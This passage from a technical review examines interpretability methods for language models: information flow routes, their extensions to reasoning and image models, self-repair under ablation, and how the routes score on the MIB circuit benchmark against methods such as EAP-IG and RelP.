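Path patching had given these copying heads less weight than the past-tense heads. Both English prompts require a form of "walk", so the copying heads do much the same thing in each, and patching removes little of their effect. This supports Ferrando and Voita's argument that patching can underrate components that matter for both prompts. The ablation also provides evidence that such heads affect the answer, which their GPT-2 experiments did not.

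Zhang and colleagues also disabled the last few feed-forward blocks. The share of English verbs for which the right verb was the top prediction fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, the share barely changed, from about 25% to 24%, but there were few correct predictions to lose. Qwen2-0.5B therefore depends on these blocks for English verb endings, though this finding comes from ablation alone.

### Their assessment of the two methods

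Zhang and colleagues say the main advantage of routes is that they don't need pairs of contrasting prompts, which are hard to design and may not exist in some languages. The drawback, they say, is that routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. Because the method was new, they also had few earlier results to compare theirs with, whereas path patching let them check that they could reproduce known circuits.

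They also say that routes give a coarser view, in which importance "can only be computed every two layers". This probably refers to how each edge joins neighbouring nodes in the residual stream, so routes don't directly link heads in different layers the way path patching can.

They used routes to find heads that are active in either language and patching to work out what particular heads do. This combination seems sensible. In the past-tense task, routes made the Chinese comparison possible, and the interventions distinguished heads that changed the prediction from heads that were merely active.

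### From an answer back through the reasoning

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the routes for the answer may not show how the model worked it out. Suppose a model reads a word problem, writes "42 + 34 = 76" and then answers 76. The routes for the answer may lead to the "76" in the reasoning, where the backward search stops at that token's starting vector. To see why the model wrote that "76", a researcher needs the routes for the earlier prediction that produced it.

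Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how serious this is for AttnLRP, another attribution method, on Qwen3-8B. As the reasoning got longer, the share of credit that went to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of key input words that AttnLRP ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

FlashTrace modifies information flow routes in two ways. It keeps the proximity formula but applies it to a span of tokens instead of one, and it repeats the calculation to follow the reasoning backwards. The first pass scores every earlier token by its contribution to the answer. The second pass finds what contributed to the reasoning tokens, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. Further passes can repeat this step.

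Scoring each token in a long chain of reasoning separately would take too long, so Pan and colleagues add up the vectors of all the tokens in the span before measuring proximity:

Y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ

Z = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ

They then calculate the proximity of Z to Y. The y vectors belong to the m target tokens, and the z vectors are one source's contributions to them. A head transforms a source token's vector in the same way for every target, and only the attention weight differs. If a source's weights for three target tokens are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its total contribution is 0.6 times its transformed vector. The method therefore transforms each source token only once, however long the span is.

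The saving has a price, because contributions to different target tokens can cancel in the sum. Suppose each vector has only one coordinate and the span has two tokens:

| | First target token | Second target token | Both added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from source A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Contribution from source B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Importance of source A | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

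Source A is the larger contributor to both tokens but has no importance for the span. Vectors with thousands of coordinates won't cancel this completely, but a source that pushes different target tokens in different directions will still score lower than if each token were counted separately.

Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not the token's causal effect. They therefore tested the rankings by altering the input, and report that even one extra pass through the reasoning improved the results.

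Like the original routes, FlashTrace doesn't show whether a word made the answer more or less likely. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with signed scores. It compares the original prompt with one that masks the words under study, so it needs a second run of the model. The paper uses routes and FlashTrace as baselines on Qwen3-8B.

### Models that read images

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, applied routes to models that reason about pictures, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. These models split an image into patches and process them as tokens alongside the words. The routes again served as a baseline, and the researchers used them to rank input tokens rather than to draw a graph.

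In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but the ten highest-ranked tokens included no image patches with either the original routes or FlashTrace. Answer letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. The model could have guessed the number, but Yuan and colleagues found that the rankings favored text more generally, including when the relevant part of the image was clear.

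Part of the problem may be that a picture spreads its information over many tokens. If a dog covers 20 patches and each contributes a little, a single answer letter can outrank each of them, even if the patches contribute more in total. Adding up the scores of neighbouring patches before ranking them would show how much this matters.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that methods which follow only the strongest paths miss visual evidence. In one of their example questions, an officer's cap was an important clue. By their contribution scores, the patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 for its direct contribution to the answer, 51st for its strongest path through the reasoning, and 2nd for the sum of all its paths. Information flow routes discard weak edges at every node, so they could lose evidence of this kind, although this is one example and the scores come from a different formula.

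## Tests by intervention: whether the selected edges affect the output

Ferrando and Voita never disable the parts their method selects. They present this as an advantage because it avoids self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is disabled.

Others see the lack of intervention as a weakness. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) classifies information flow routes as non-causal because the method relies on the similarity between vectors and never tests whether an edge affects the answer.

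### How much self-repair distorts an ablation

Ferrando and Voita cite two studies of self-repair. One of them, *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made it robust to missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. They first measured a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far that logit fell. If replacing the output of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair.

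Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from the normalization step before the logits and requires no response from other heads or feed-forward blocks. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the smaller divisor multiplies the rest by 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the self-repair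 of direct effects.

These results support Ferrando and Voita's caution about ablating one component on one prompt, where the repair is least predictable. They are a weaker argument against ablation in general, because a researcher can average over many prompts or also disable the backup components.

### A large contribution can leave the answer unchanged

The measured effect of removing a head depends on which output tokens the researcher compares. Suppose a head at the final "to" writes a large vector that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 5 each. The routes would probably include this head. Removing it would not change the gap between the two names, so a researcher who measures only that gap would find no effect. But without the head, a word such as "the" might have a higher logit than either name.

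Contributions can also mislead when components act in a chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an early block in a model might write something that a later head removes. The prediction depends on the later head, and the head's output depends on the early block, but the prediction would be the same without the early block.

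The backward search compares each edge only with the node it enters, so it can't rule out such a chain. Mueller notes that the problem would not arise if all the information had to pass through the intermediate point, as it does through a layer's entire residual stream. But a node in the routes is the residual-stream vector of one token, so information can bypass it through other tokens.

Mueller, the first author of *MIB*, finds faults in interventions too. If two components can each produce the same effect alone, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will miss both. Measuring contributions could find both. A method that requires every component to affect the output can also leave out the steps that produced an important intermediate result.

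Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues a numbered list and found a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item. The study's circuit showed nothing feeding into this unit. Mueller repeated the search with the unit's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. He found units that detect particular numbers, then units for sequences of numbers, then units for increasing sequences.

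The second search also found units that respond to numbers in citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Mueller concludes that a researcher who wants to understand how a model builds its answer should keep some of these local connections, but that keeping all of them would make the graph unreadable. Information flow routes consist entirely of local connections, so we should expect many of those connections to have little effect on the answer.

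### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests this directly. Mueller and colleagues built it because researchers had usually compared new methods with old ones on tests of their own choosing. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, on four tasks:

- indirect object identification, as in the Mary and John sentence
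- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- multiple-choice science questions at school level from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), divided into an easy set and a challenge set

They tested models only on tasks they could do reasonably well, which left 11 combinations of task and model.

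Each prompt has altered versions. One altered version of the Mary and John sentence changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on the original prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it takes on the altered prompt. They then measure the difference between the logits of the two answers.

Faithfulness compares this gap with two reference points, the gap in the full model and the gap when every edge has its altered value:

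faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with everything replaced) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything replaced)

Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 4 when everything is replaced. A circuit in which "Mary" leads by 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit gives the same gap as the full model, and a value above 1 means it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

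Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it against size. They calculate two scores from this curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it favours components that help the model give the right answer.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means the circuit matches the full model at every size.

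Using many sizes avoids the choice of a single threshold.

### Turning routes into circuits of components

Unlike in Ferrando and Voita's graph, the nodes in the benchmark's graph are components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge runs from one component to a later one. Mueller and colleagues applied the same proximity formula to these edges. For example, the importance of an edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9 is the share of the vector entering head 9.9 that came from head 7.9.

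This loses some of the detail in the routes. An edge between two components covers all token positions, so the circuit can't include head 9.9 at the final "to" but leave it out at "store". The original method also produces a separate graph for each prediction, while the benchmark needs one circuit per task.

All the heads in a layer read the same residual-stream vector, so this formula gives head 7.9's connections to the heads in layer 9 equal importance, whether or not those heads use what 7.9 wrote. The new edges therefore don't show which later heads use an earlier head's output, even though they link particular heads and the original edges don't.

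The scores also needed a special selection procedure. For most methods, Mueller and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges in the whole model. But an edge's importance is its share of the total contribution to one node, so this procedure could fill the circuit with early edges that have no path to the output. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer receives only the starting vector, so the edge between them has an importance of 1, while the 157 vectors that reach the output average about 0.006.

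Mueller and colleagues therefore used a greedy search for the routes. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the strongest edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. This guarantees a connected circuit, but it doesn't make scores at different nodes comparable. Once an early component is in the circuit, the search will add an edge into it with a score of 0.5 before an edge from a name mover head to the output with a score of 0.02. Small circuits could fill up with early edges and leave out heads that determine the answer.

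### The scores

The table compares the routes with random circuits and with EAP-IG-inputs, the method that performed best overall. EAP-IG-inputs estimates the effect of patching each edge by multiplying the change in a component's output between the original and altered prompts by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer gap is to that change. It averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts. All figures are CMD values, so lower is better.

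| Task | Model | Routes | Random | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Qwen-2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Colour questions | Gemma-2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
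| Colour questions | Llama-3.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The routes beat random circuits in eight of the 11 combinations and did worse in three. In three of those eight, the difference was only 0.02 to 0.06, although Mueller and colleagues describe the routes as significantly better than random in most cases. The routes' average score was 0.61, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs.

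The routes did best on arithmetic, with 0.24 on addition and 0.20 on subtraction. They also did fairly well on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, where Ferrando and Voita had found many of the known heads. On the same task in Llama-3.1, they did worse than random, so overlap with the known circuit in one small model was a poor predictor of the method's performance elsewhere.

Mueller and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a private test set. Most scores barely changed, but the routes' score on the ARC challenge questions improved from 0.76 to 0.53, which is better than random. The routes still did worse than random on indirect objects in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, scoring 0.75 and 0.89.

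CPR gives almost the same picture. Some results from the public test set:

| Task | Model | Routes | Random | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.20 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

CPR equals 1 minus CMD as long as faithfulness stays at or below 1, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The routes' two scores add up to 1 in nine of the 11 combinations. EAP-IG-inputs can reach a CPR far above 1 because it can leave out components that lower the right answer's score, such as negative name movers. The routes have no target token, so they can't separate components that help the right answer from those that hurt it.

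The routes' CMD and CPR scores for indirect objects in Llama-3.1 add up to 0.92, but the two scores must add up to at least 1 if they come from the same set of circuits. Either they come from different circuits or one of them is wrong. The private scores, 0.89 and 0.11, are consistent with each other and lead to the same conclusion.

### Large circuits dominate the scores

Both scores are areas, so they depend mostly on large circuits. The benchmark's sizes include 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and half of the horizontal axis lies between the last two. Applying the trapezoidal rule to these sizes gives the following weights:

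| Share of the model's edges in the circuit | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 5% or less (six circuits) | 7% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1. A method whose smaller circuits preserve nothing would therefore have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random circuits score. When the routes have a CPR of 0.09, at least one of their circuits must have negative faithfulness, which means that keeping its edges moved the model further towards the wrong answer than replacing everything did.

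The weights also make the GPT-2 result less impressive. The full model supplies 0.25 of the 0.58 CPR, and the circuit with half of the edges could supply the other 0.33 by itself if its faithfulness were a little over 0.8. The score therefore doesn't show that the routes can find a small circuit that preserves the behaviour, although Ferrando and Voita's method is meant to produce small graphs. The arithmetic score is too high to come from the full model and the half-size circuit alone, so circuits with 20% of the edges or fewer must also preserve some of the behaviour.

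### A model with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model whose circuit they knew in advance, so they could check the selected edges against the correct ones. The model has six layers with four heads each, and they trained it to perform indirect object identification with a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit.

The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 on average.

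| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching, with average values | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Here the routes tied with EAP-IG-inputs, which far outperformed them on every combination in the main test. The proximity formula can therefore pick out edges that a model uses, at least in a tiny model that has learned a task in a prescribed way.

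The result for exact patching is a reason for caution about this test, because exact patching scored well below chance even though it measures the effect of each edge instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is so slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

### Whether the benchmark is fair to the routes

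The benchmark arguably measures something the routes were never meant to estimate. Like other patching experiments, it does not reward including components that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, the routes may correctly include a previous-token head at "store", but its edges count toward the circuit's edge limit without improving the score.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours methods that use the altered prompts to find a circuit over those that use average values. The first group does better, which they expected because its search more closely resembles the test. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with altered prompts and 0.29 with averages.

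This advantage explains only part of the gap. Even with average values, edge attribution patching beat the routes in all 11 combinations, with a mean CMD of 0.19 compared with 0.61 for the routes. It still measures effects on the difference between the two answers, while the routes measure contributions to the whole vector. Lacking a target therefore probably hurts the routes more than lacking an altered prompt.

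Self-repair is not a good explanation for the low scores either. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so only backup heads inside the circuit can compensate.

A more serious objection is that Mueller and colleagues changed the method. Ferrando and Voita's graph for the Mary and John sentence might contain a few edges that lead from "Mary" to the final "to". Mueller and colleagues tested circuits of components that apply at every position and to every prompt in a task, and chose them with a greedy search that can favour early layers. The scores are good evidence against using this version to find a task's circuit, but weaker evidence about whether the original graphs identify the parts behind a single prediction.

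A direct test would keep the token positions, replace everything outside the routes for each prompt, and repeat this at several values of τ. Using average values over ordinary text as replacements, as well as values from an altered prompt, would partly count the effect of components that matter in any sentence. Random graphs of the same size would provide a baseline.

### Later use of the scores

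The benchmark results have already influenced how other researchers treat the method. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve circuits by combining scores from several methods. Their group included Hakimi, who had used routes to study OLMo-7B. They tried adding routes but found the results "clearly weaker" than those of EAP-IG-inputs and left routes out of their entry. They give no figures, and they used the same normalized scores and greedy search as the benchmark.

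*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compares a method called RelP with several baselines, including the routes. Across the five Llama-3.1 combinations, the average CMD was 0.59 for the routes, 0.74 for random circuits and 0.08 for RelP. Arora and colleagues took the figures for the routes and random circuits from the original benchmark, so their table is not a second test of the routes.

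Comparing the routes with RelP helps to narrow down what went wrong. Like Ferrando and Voita, Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalization divisor at the values they took on the prompt, yet RelP had a CMD of 0.01 for indirect objects in Llama-3.1, where the routes scored 0.83.

Fixing these values is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the routes' low scores. After this shared step, RelP uses one backward pass and the difference between the original and altered prompts to calculate how much each edge affects the gap between the two answers, whereas the routes calculate each edge's share of a vector. The comparison suggests that a researcher could get far better results on this benchmark while keeping much of the routes' speed, but would have to choose a target and, in this version, write an altered prompt.

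### A related method with its own ablation test

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, preprint, September 2026) tests a simpler way to trace connections from one forward pass. It scores each attention connection by multiplying its weight by the length of the source token's value vector. The method starts at the position that predicts the answer, keeps the 15 highest-scoring connections, and repeats this from the tokens those connections came from, for four steps in total. It ignores connections from a token to itself, and connections to the first token when that token acts as an attention sink.

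Manvi and Tajreen's score ignores the direction of each vector, their graph has no feed-forward blocks, and they keep a fixed number of connections at each step, so their work is not a replication of information flow routes. They don't compare their graphs with the routes, and they mistakenly cite Ferrando and Voita among methods that find circuits by intervening repeatedly.

While the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues keeps the selected edges and replaces the rest to test whether the selection is enough, Manvi and Tajreen remove the selected connections to test whether the model needs them. They set the chosen attention weights to zero, rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again, and measure how far the score for the right answer falls. For comparison, they do the same with ten random sets of connections, each the same size as the selected set.

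The tests used 100 prompts for each combination of task and model. Besides indirect object identification, they covered induction, in which the model has to continue a repeated pattern such as "The cat sat. The cat". The score is the logit of the correct next word for induction and the difference between the two names' logits for indirect object identification.

| Task | Model | Average connections removed | Fall after removing them | Fall after removing random ones | Prompts where random did as much damage or more |
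|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

Removing the selected connections did more damage than removing random ones in every combination. On induction prompts, the selected connections often included the previous-token and induction heads other researchers had identified in GPT-2 Small, but only sometimes included the known heads in later layers. Manvi and Tajreen therefore claim to have found part of a working mechanism rather than the whole circuit.

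However, the comparison with random connections exaggerates how well the method selects connections. The score rises with attention weight, so the selected connections carry much more attention than random ones. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.60 and splits the remaining 0.40 among 13 other tokens, about 0.03 each. Removing the connection to "Mary" redirects 60% of the head's attention, compared with only 3% for one of the others. Removing "Mary" would therefore disrupt the head far more, even if the model made no use of what the head read from that token.

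Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of the difference comes from the amount of attention removed. A fairer baseline would use random sets that carry the same total weight as the selected connections. They expect this to shrink the difference but haven't measured by how much, so the fall of 4.42 against 0.09 doesn't show how much better their score is at choosing connections than a random choice with the same total weight.
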